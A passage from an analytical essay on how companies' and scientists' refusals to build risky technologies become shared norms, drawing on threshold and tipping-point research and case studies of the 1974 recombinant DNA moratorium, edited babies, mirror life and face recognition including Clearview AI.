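A norm starts with a few advocates, known as norm entrepreneurs. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues wanted armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral, but commanders were used to treating captured medics as spoils of war. New norms usually have to displace old ones, which can take a very long time. Campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls in 1848, and by 1930 the movement had won over twenty countries.

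The tipping point comes when enough states have adopted the norm for others to follow without much pressure at home. Finnemore and Sikkink say this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted it. Women's suffrage reached that share in 1930, and some 48 more countries adopted it over the next twenty years. Sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines in May 1997, and 124 did by that December. It also matters which states adopt the norm, because it can't achieve its purpose without certain "critical" ones. Britain and France made land mines, so their support counted for more than that of a country with none.

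In the second stage, which Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade, states adopt the norm largely because other states have. Governments praise and shame one another, sometimes backed by sanctions, and leaders want their country to belong and to be well thought of. In the last stage the norm becomes a habit and people stop discussing it, just as few people now debate whether women should vote. Professional training helps at this stage because it teaches newcomers what to value as well as how to do the job.

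Many norms never reach the tipping point. Norms seem more likely to reach it if they are clear and specific, or if they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and few steps separate the cause from the harm. A refusal to make fake nude images has most of these advantages, since the rule is simple and the victim is easy to identify. Refusing to speed up AI research in general has few of them, because people dispute the harm, which would take many steps to come about.

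The theory doesn't fit AI companies neatly. Nearly every leading developer is critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, so a norm could fail to reach its tipping point even if a third of them, which might be only two companies, adopted it. The land mine treaty bound the countries that joined it even though the United States refused to. But if one AI company sells a capability worldwide, people everywhere can buy it, whatever the other companies have decided.

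### Five labs and their thresholds

A refusal can spread through one group of companies but fail to spread through another that is almost identical. Granovetter (1978) explains why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. In his model, each person joins in only after a certain number of others have, because at that point the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. That number is the person's threshold. His example is a crowd that might riot, but the reasoning also applies to five AI labs deciding whether to stop work on a capability.

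| Lab | Others who must stop first | The same, with one change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 4 |
| **Labs that stop** | **5** | **1** |

In the first group, A stops without waiting for anyone. B stops once A has, and C stops once both A and B have. D and E then follow, so all five labs stop. In the second group, A again stops without waiting, but B now waits for two others to stop. None of the remaining labs will stop when only one other has, so A is the only lab that stops.

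The average threshold has risen only from 2 to 2.2. Granovetter concludes that it's risky to infer what people want from what their group does. Someone who saw only A stop might decide that the other four labs were determined to go ahead, when each of them would stop if enough others did. People who argue that a rival will build the capability anyway often rely on this kind of inference.

Persuading one developer to stop can therefore lead several others to stop. If a big customer persuaded B to stop in the second group, C, D and E would follow in turn. But if five labs each promise to stop as soon as another does, all five will keep going, because none will go first. Conditional promises lead to restraint only if at least one developer stops unilaterally or there is some way for everyone to stop at once, such as an agreement or a law.

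The model assumes that joining in gets easier as more people do it. This is true of a riot, where a bigger crowd makes each person's arrest less likely. But each AI lab that stops makes the remaining ones look worse and also leaves them more customers. If the capability is very profitable, the last lab may find it harder to stop than the first did, and may continue even after all the others have stopped. The simple model also assumes that nobody who joins later drops out, but a lab that stops can start again.

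### How large a minority has to be

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a committed minority can overturn an established convention. They divided 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a face. Both people typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own partners' answers, but every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different one.

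In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and all five kept the old name. By the last round, only 6% of ordinary participants, on average, were using the new one. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of ordinary participants switched. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

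Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to hold everywhere. A review of this kind of research by Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, found an average tipping point of 24% in models and 27% in empirical studies, within a range of 10% to 43%. These percentages mean little for a group of five labs, where a quarter is 1.25 labs. The experiment also left out the main difficulty with restraint, which is that a company can gain a lot by selling what its rivals have given up. In the experiment, nobody could gain by going back to the old name once everyone else had switched.

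*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) describes a later experiment that made change harder. Groups of twenty people chose repeatedly between two options, and anyone who differed from most of the group paid a penalty. The researchers gradually changed the rewards until nearly everyone would have preferred the new option. According to the researchers' own summary, VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, none of the six groups switched when 43% of a group had to move before the rest had an incentive to follow. When the researchers lowered that threshold to 30% or 23%, eleven of twelve groups switched.

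Information about what members preferred also helped. Even with the threshold at 43%, ten of twelve groups changed after the researchers held a poll or published those preferences. People often misjudge what others want. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s in which every landlord questioned in Oregon was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. AI executives may be making the same mistake about one another. An easy way to find out would be for each company to state publicly what it would give up and on what terms. This would not stop executives who do want to go ahead.

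### The race to the top

Anthropic has a theory of how one company can change the others, which it calls the race to the top. Amodei (2026), in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes this as showing that responsible practices are possible and then using market pressure to spread them, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract talented people, so rivals have to match them. Published risk analyses also help the public oversee the industry.

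His main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in X. He has sometimes seen the same thing happen with customers and the media.

This fits Bicchieri's definition well. A rival that loses a good engineer over X learns that people expect X and will punish companies that lack it. In Granovetter's terms, the loss lowers the rival's threshold. But the evidence comes from a chief executive whose company benefits from the story, and he doesn't say how many practices spread. A company can also be interested in a practice without adopting it. The usual example is the written safety frameworks that several AI companies adopted after Anthropic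 published one, and a framework costs a company much less than abandoning a product. Fear of losing a few recruits may lead a rival to publish its safety tests, but it is unlikely to make the rival give up a large source of revenue.

Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company has more influence over the others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

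Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this downside may be too great. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to run its race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. That would not be worthwhile if Anthropic's own standard of safety is "still woefully inadequate", as he believes. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. He likes the recruitment tactic but worries that some candidates mention X only to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turned down.

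Amodei concedes much of this, including that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. They still disagree about whether the extra influence that comes with leading is worth the extra speed, and neither tries to measure it. On refusals in particular, Mowshowitz has the better case. A company far behind the frontier can't credibly decline an advanced capability, because it couldn't have built it anyway. But a company only has to be close enough to the frontier that it gives something up by refusing, which doesn't require being first.

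### How a released technology changes what people accept

Developers also change norms by releasing new technology. According to Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, people follow most of their moral rules as routines, without thinking about them. When a new technology unsettles a routine, people argue about it and sometimes settle into a new one. For example, religious authorities in the Netherlands warned when the contraceptive pill arrived that it would undermine sexual morality. Swierstra points out that sexual morality did change and that the pill contributed a great deal, although most of his readers wouldn't call the change corruption.

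Technologies have this effect in several ways. They can make an old choice less risky, as the pill did for sex by making pregnancy less likely. They can change what people expect of one another, as mobile phones did when being out of the house stopped being an excuse for not answering. The philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Sætra have catalogued these mechanisms. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to their catalogue, adds that moral concepts play a part. One of its examples is "brain death". Once ventilators could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, people needed a new idea of death to decide what doctors were allowed to do, including whether they could take organs for transplant.

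Swierstra argues that technology and values influence each other. Concern for the environment, for example, has shaped the technologies that engineers now develop. Swierstra therefore rejects some enthusiasts' conclusion that resistance is pointless because values always adapt to technology in the end.

AI companies can lower their own standards by a similar process. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its central idea from a study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. When an organisation repeatedly breaks a safety rule and nothing goes wrong, its staff come to regard the breach as normal. Older industries can check themselves against standards developed over decades, often after accidents. AI has no mature standards, so common practice becomes the baseline. Users' standards may also shift. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) suggests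 that researchers may come to accept particular uses of AI as their colleagues adopt them, though this is conjecture and attitudes could also go the other way.

Once one developer releases a system, it is harder for others to refuse to build it. The next developer has to withhold something its customers can already buy elsewhere, and its own staff may no longer see why anyone objected.

### Nobody elected the developers

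This gives unelected developers a great deal of influence. By adopting a norm, a few private companies could decide what billions of people may use. They might agree to shun a product that threatens their main business and call the decision ethical. Even sincere companies would bring their own outlook to the choice of norms. Finnemore and Sikkink note that economists at the World Bank resisted norms about poverty and basic needs partly because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. AI companies might likewise favour norms about dangers their engineers know how to test for.

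One reply is that building sets norms too. A company that releases a system for inferring strangers' private lives from public information changes how much privacy everyone can expect, and nobody elected it to do that either. So developers can't avoid having an influence, but this doesn't give them any authority. If both building and declining impose something on other people, the better conclusion is that someone more accountable should decide.

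Releasing a product also lets other people take part in the decision more than declining to build it does. Users can try the product and reject it, and legislators can see what they would be regulating. If the company refuses to build it, they may have only the company's word that the danger was real. This counts in favour of release when the users bear the risk themselves, but much less when the harm falls on others, as it does with fake nude images.

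Another reply is that a refusal is easier to reverse than a release. A company that withholds a model in May can release it in June, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. This is a good reason for a company to wait when it is unsure. The difference is smaller for a model that runs only on the company's own computers, because the company can switch it off. By then, though, its customers may depend on it. Waiting can also do permanent harm, as the ban on strep A vaccine trials did.

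This reply also gets weaker as the refusal succeeds. One company can change its policy quickly, but a norm is much harder to remove. Bicchieri warns that norms can survive even when most people privately dislike them, because each person takes the others' compliance as a sign of approval. Everall and colleagues list limited reversibility among the main characteristics of social tipping. In one version of the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, participants set the penalties for nonconformity themselves, and set them so high that five of six groups stayed with a norm that nearly everyone wanted to drop. Developers could likewise get stuck with a norm against a capability that later turned out to be safe.

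The strength of the legitimacy objection depends on what the developer does. A company that declines to make a product is using a freedom that every business has, and its customers can go elsewhere. It needs a better justification if it also persuades rivals, recruits and customers to treat the product as shameful, because it is then trying to limit what everyone can buy. Unfortunately, a refusal often has little effect without such a campaign.

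A developer can answer part of the objection by publishing its evidence, saying what would change its mind, and setting a date when the refusal lapses unless the developer makes the case again. It can also ask legislators to decide. If they permit the capability after a proper debate, the developer still doesn't have to build it, but has much less reason to condemn the companies that do.

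## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976: scientists who stopped before the law asked

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists held back from some research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy the result. The group published their reasons, said what would end the restraint and asked a government agency to take over. Those steps are much of what can make a refusal legitimate.

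### From a private refusal to a public letter

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg dropped the experiment.

Two years later many more laboratories could have done the experiment. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco had found a simple way to splice genes into plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Other scientists wrote to ask for the plasmids, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. Others were prepared to do the work he had privately refused to do, as the replaceability argument predicted, so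 he tried to organise a collective refusal.

Scientists at a 1973 conference had already asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers, and the academy made Berg chairman of a committee. It met at MIT in April 1974. Its letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July and asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

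- making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The letter asked only for careful thought about a third type of experiment, putting animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. An international meeting early the next year would decide how to proceed. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

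### What replaced the halt

Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says it was "universally observed" and calls it the first in the history of science. It lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists and a few lawyers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975.

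Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference decided that most recombinant DNA work should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Containment | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
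|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally swap genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the lab |
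| High | Work that could produce a severe danger to staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |
| Deferred | Copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or toxin genes; large cultures that could make harmful products | None yet good enough |

Berg's abandoned experiment was now allowed, but only with moderate containment and weakened bacteria. Requiring weakened bacteria was the conference's most inventive idea. Air locks depend on people using them properly, but a microbe that can't survive outside the laboratory is much less dangerous if someone makes a mistake. Such bacteria were still being developed, so some experiments had to wait well beyond the seven-month pause.

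The statement had no legal force. NIH issued its own guidelines in June 1976, which *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, says were modeled on the conference's rules. Laboratories that took NIH money could lose it if they disobeyed the guidelines. Private companies could follow them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 to cover everyone but passed none, so in the United States the halt led to a condition on grants rather than a general law. In Britain, a working party on the same issue had reported to Parliament a month before Asilomar.

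The epidemics that some people feared never came, and NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of the decade. The halt was still reasonable, because nobody could have known the outcome in 1974 and a seven-month delay was a small sacrifice for time to design precautions. Berg and colleagues had expected some of the hazards to prove smaller than they seemed, and they asked for regular reassessment so that the rules could change.

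### Why it held

Few people could do the experiments, and several of the most important, including Cohen and Boyer, had signed the letter. Other laboratories were asking Cohen for plasmids, so the signatories had some idea of who was planning what and some control over who could start. In the terms of the norm life cycle, the movement had its "critical" members from the beginning.

Most of these scientists also depended on public grants. A researcher who ignored the halt risked angering the colleagues who reviewed grant applications and, after 1976, losing the grant itself. Governments still restrict research by withholding funding. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines the areas of biology that the government considers most dangerous and bars federal funding for them. A funder has much less power over a company that can raise money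 from investors.

The field had little private money in 1974. The Asilomar statement says the techniques had "as yet" no practical application. But Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. In 1977, scientists at Boyer's university who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet approved. They later said they had destroyed the results and started again. This small breach came soon after the field became commercially valuable. By contrast, the 2023 letter asking for an AI pause went to companies that were already selling the technology.

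The request was also easy to accept because it was narrow. A laboratory could continue most of its work, and the promised meeting gave everyone reason to expect that the rest would soon resume. Alexander Capron, a law professor who attended Asilomar, told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025) that concern about the dangers had prompted the meeting, but most attendees were excited about the research and keen to get on with it. Their eagerness makes their compliance more impressive, but the case is limited as evidence because they only had to postpone the research, not give it up.

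One case can't show which of these conditions mattered most. The leading AI companies share only the first, since few organisations can train a frontier model.

### What the scientists left off the agenda

Critics of Asilomar mainly object to the narrow agenda that made agreement possible. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the meeting excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and dealt with "the means, not the ends". GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes him with approval. Biological weapons were the most serious omission. Matthew Cobb, a zoologist and historian at the University of Manchester, thinks the organisers left them out deliberately, according to Biosafety Now's *spineless again*.

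Events soon strengthened this criticism. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union began a large secret programme to apply the new genetics to weapons, and its scientists later made disease-causing bacteria that resisted antibiotics. This was close to the first type of experiment that the Berg letter had asked everyone to defer, so "universally observed" can only describe open science. An appeal among colleagues works on people who care what their colleagues think, and it could do little to restrain a military laboratory whose work those colleagues never saw.

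The other criticism is about who took part. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves. Hurlbut thinks this can get the public to go along and protect scientists' freedom for a while, but in the long run has bred distrust. An early sign came in July 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of residents with no expertise in the field spent months questioning scientists on both sides. It then recommended allowing the work under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, and the council agreed.

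The Cambridge panel weakens the usual excuse that the subject is too technical to involve the public. But the panel had months to deliberate and NIH rules to start from. The signatories in July 1974 had to act quickly, and their request to wait took no decision away from anyone. The objection to leaving the public out applies better to Asilomar, where a group made up mostly of scientists decided that the work should resume and on what terms.

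The organisers of "The Spirit of Asilomar", a summit held in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, tried to correct both faults. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, more than 300 people came, including regulators, social scientists, artists and journalists, and biological weapons were on the programme. The participants issued a set of appeals called entreaties. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes one that proposes ways to judge the hazards of engineered organisms that people deliberately release into soil or water, where the containment rules of 1975 don't help. The wider guest list probably produced better questions, but it didn't resolve Hurlbut's objection, because the organisers still chose the guests.

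Asilomar also has defenders. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, a report on the anniversary meeting, Cobb (2025) says that readers who use insulin should be thankful for genetic engineering and for Asilomar, because engineered microbes now make the drug.

### He Jiankui and the edited babies

Human genetic intervention, one of the subjects left out of the discussions in 1975, later tested another scientific norm. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR let scientists change chosen stretches of DNA, and a child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on. An international summit in 2015 concluded that it would be irresponsible to create such a child until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and there was broad social agreement, but that research could continue on embryos that would not be implanted.

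In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Because their father carried HIV, he had tried to disable the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Doctors already had a safe way to prevent fathers from passing on HIV, so the edit exposed the girls to risks for very little medical benefit. A third edited child was born later.

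Most of the conditions that had protected the 1974 halt were missing. Gene-editing materials were cheap and easy to obtain, so no small group could notice who was asking for them. He Jiankui had raised some of his own money, and a court later found that his team had forged ethics documents. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none raised the alarm in public. The norm therefore had wide support but was almost never enforced before the births.

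Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. When the biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to produce edited babies too, Russia's health ministry called the plan premature. The breach did not set off a series of others, and it gave China a reason to turn the norm into law. Qiu (2026), in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, doubts that regulation alone can fix the conditions that gave Chinese biotechnology its reputation as the "Wild East".

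In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a worldwide moratorium in which each country would forbid such births for a fixed period. Governments never adopted one. The technique has since improved. In June 2026 scientists reported that they had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the alarm among their colleagues. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) explains that the scientists used a newer method that may make engineered embryos possible. There is also medical demand for it. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that gene-editing treatments now save patients who can still pass their disease to their children.

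This norm's weakness is that much of the case for it rested on safety. People who wanted to wait because the tools were crude will have to decide what they think once the tools are good. Laboratories have improved their accuracy, but that has not brought society closer to the broad agreement that was the 2015 summit's other condition.

### Mirror life

The most recent appeal concerns mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many of the molecules of life could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria might all fail to stop it.

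In December 2024, 38 scientists, by the count in CNRS Le Journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, warned against creating mirror life. Their article in *Science*, published with a 299-page technical report, said they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", as quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes their request as one for a moratorium and a public dialogue. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, so, like Berg, they were asking others to give up work they had already given up themselves.

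Two years later the request is holding. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in November that nobody had created such an organism. The science writer Tom Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be trying, and that success would probably take another 10 to 30 years. This is weak evidence of restraint, since nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in two years anyway. Scientists also give up little by holding back. According to *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, mirror life has no practical benefit to weigh against the danger.

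The harder question is whether to restrict the research that could lead to a mirror cell. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Progress in both fields could make a mirror cell possible without anyone breaking the norm against building one. *Mirror Life* (2025) reports that by September 2025 scientists were debating in *Nature* whether research on the molecules should stop too. Banning that research would give up likely medicines to prevent an organism that may be decades away, but banning only the final step would leave very little time to catch a mistake.

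No binding international rule has followed so far. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that a code of conduct and pledges by scientists and funders could prepare the way for regulation. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to define "red lines".

Asilomar's solution, resuming the work under containment and adjusting the rules with experience, may not be possible for mirror life. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn that containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to pursue treaties and legislation now, and to promise never to develop mirror life "even if other actors are suspected of pursuing it". That is unilateral restraint by a whole country, and the replaceability argument has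 little force against it because a second mirror bacterium would give no protection against the first and could also escape.

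## Identifying strangers by their faces: a refusal that a start-up ignored

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but Google had already built a system that could identify people in photographs by their faces when it decided to withhold it. "We actually built that technology and we withheld it," Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, told a conference on 31 May 2011. *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, by Consumer Watchdog, was sceptical of him but reported his saying that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then stopped. Schmidt told an audience at the University of Minnesota that the system had a 50% chance of identifying anyone who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online, the Star Tribune reported.

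Earlier that month Schmidt had said that building a face database would be "crossing the creepy line", as quoted in Newser's *Google* (2011). He also worried that popularising the technology might lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences, according to IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011). So Google was protecting its freedom from regulation as well as other people's privacy. Schmidt declined even though he accepted the factual half of the replaceability argument, predicting that "some company, by the way, is going to cross that line".

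Google declined to offer a way to identify strangers by their faces, but it kept using face recognition for other purposes. It bought a face recognition company, Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, within two months of Schmidt's statement, and Google Photos later grouped pictures of the same person within a user's own albums. In 2013 Google extended its refusal to other companies by banning face recognition apps from Google Glass, its early smart glasses. The ban was easier to enforce than a norm because Google controlled which apps the device's official store carried.

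### From a face to a name

A face search starts with a program that finds the face in a picture and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, called a faceprint. Engineers train the network on many photographs until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. FaceNet, a system Google researchers described in 2015, used 128 numbers for each face.

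To identify a stranger, the program makes a faceprint from the new photograph and measures its distance from each faceprint in a database. It returns the closest pictures, with links to the pages they came from. The name usually comes from those pages, such as a social media profile or a staff directory. The database matters as much as the network, because the program can't identify a person whose picture isn't in it.

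A large database also produces more mistakes. Even if the program wrongly matches two different people only once in every million comparisons, a search of three billion pictures would produce about 3,000 false matches. Someone has to choose among the most likely results, and police can arrest a person who only looks like the suspect. US government tests in 2019 found that many systems made more false matches for Black and East Asian faces than for white ones.

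In 2011 few companies had the experts, computers and photographs needed to identify strangers well by their faces, though a basic system was already possible. That year researchers at Carnegie Mellon University photographed students on campus and identified about a third of them from public Facebook pictures, using Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition's software. Better systems became much easier to build over the next few years, as Google and Facebook published their methods, academics released a free program based on FaceNet, and people kept posting labelled pictures of themselves.

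Google withheld its face-recognition product, but its researchers published much of the method, so the company could not know who was using that method. In recombinant DNA research, by contrast, Stanley Cohen could see who was asking for his plasmids.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a small New York company, combined the published methods with pictures it had copied from the web without asking anyone. Its co-founder Hoan Ton-That was a programmer with no background in face recognition. The journalist Kashmir Hill, who exposed the company, told Tate (2023), in *Face Scanning and the Freedom to Be Stupid in Public*, that she had assumed a mastermind was behind it but found a small team that was not especially technical.

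Most of the public learned about Clearview from Hill's *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*, published in the New York Times in January 2020. Clearview said it had more than three billion images from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other websites. Hundreds of law enforcement agencies had used Clearview, from local police in Florida to the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. It could find almost anyone with a picture online, whereas older police systems mostly searched government collections such as mugshots, which often left out people who had never been arrested.

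Clearview had also licensed the app to some companies for security. It claimed to sell only to law enforcement, but a data breach weeks later showed that its customer list included many commercial organisations, according to Wikipedia's *Clearview AI*.

The database kept growing after the exposure. Hill later told EFF, a digital rights group, that it had reached 30 billion images and that Clearview said it was adding about 75 million a day. Clearview has since claimed more than 40 billion on its website, as quoted in Reason's *Is Facial Recognition a Useful Public Safety Tool or Something Sinister?*. At 75 million a day, the database would grow by about 27 billion a year, so the total is probably higher now.

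Clearview defends its product as a search engine for public information, no different in principle from Google's, and one that helps police find criminals, including people who abuse children. It does help some investigations. But searching for a person by name usually requires knowing the name already. Face search removes that requirement, so people can no longer count on sitting on a train or walking into a clinic without revealing who they are to everyone there. The people in the pictures also had no chance to agree to face search when the pictures were posted, and many did not post them themselves.

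In 2016, before Clearview, a Russian app called FindFace crossed Schmidt's line. It let users identify strangers from their profiles on VKontakte, a social network, and some used it to expose and harass women who had appeared in pornography. Clearview extended this kind of search to much of the web.

### Three companies stop selling to police

In June 2020, after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, three large American companies limited their face recognition businesses within four days of one another.

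| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Selling general-purpose face recognition to anyone | No end date | It left that market, but took a UK Home Office contract in 2023 that included face matching |
| Amazon | Police use of face comparison in Rekognition, its image-analysis service | One year, then from May 2021 until further notice | Amazon has not announced an end |
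| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments | Until a national law grounded in human rights | Congress has not passed one; Microsoft wrote a similar ban into its terms for OpenAI models in 2024 |

IBM's decision was the broadest because it applied to all customers, but it covered only "general-purpose" software, which left room for custom work like the Home Office contract. Amazon exempted groups that look for missing and exploited children. Microsoft's pledge covered police departments but not federal agencies. Later that month the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published emails showing that Microsoft had earlier tried to sell face recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration.

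The three decisions are weak evidence that one company's refusal caused the next. All three companies faced the same protests at the same time. Researchers had also spent two years publicising errors in the companies' systems, which misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. None of the three was among the main suppliers of face recognition to American police, so each gave up little revenue.

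The moratoria may have kept police from getting facial recognition as part of a cloud service they already paid for, but police could still buy it from specialists such as NEC and Idemia, and from Clearview, which kept selling. Hill reported that searches on Clearview rose 26% above their usual level the day after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Microsoft's pause sounded temporary, but the condition the company set has made it indefinite.

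### The laws that caught up with Clearview

Illinois passed the most effective American law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, in 2008, before any of the refusals. It requires a private company to get a person's written consent before collecting a faceprint, and it lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. For a company with millions of users, these sums can add up to billions of dollars. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the act over its feature for recognising people in photographs.

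The ACLU sued Clearview under the same law. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed never to sell database access to most private businesses nationwide, and to stop selling to Illinois police for five years. One state's law had therefore closed most of the national commercial market to Clearview, though police elsewhere could still use the app.

In a separate class action, Clearview couldn't afford a large payout, so in March 2025 a federal judge approved a deal giving the people in its database a claim on 23% of the company, a share then worth about $52 million. More than twenty state attorneys general had objected. The deal gives the victims some compensation, but they will get more money if Clearview finds more customers for its database of their faces.

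Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of €90.5 million between 2022 and 2024, excluding late penalties. They found that it had processed people's biometric data without a legal basis, and ordered it to stop and delete the data. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that these authorities have power over it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb, saying that the company was ignoring the regulators, asked Austrian prosecutors to prosecute its managers personally. Britain fined the company £7.5 million in 2022, lost an appeal over jurisdiction the next year, and won on that point in 2025. The fines probably discourage companies with European staff and bank accounts, but have had much less effect on Clearview.

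The EU's AI Act went further and banned the method. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU to build or expand a face recognition database by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The EU has banned at least this use of the technology, although David Scalzo, an early investor in Clearview, had told Hill that "you can't ban technology". The ban took effect five years after Clearview became famous and almost fourteen years after Schmidt's statement.

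The ban is also narrower than Google's earlier refusal. Google declined to identify strangers, whereas the ban covers one way of collecting the pictures. It wouldn't stop a social network from using photographs it already holds, though the network would still have to satisfy Europe's data-protection law, which generally requires explicit consent to identify people by their faces.

### Face recognition in smart glasses

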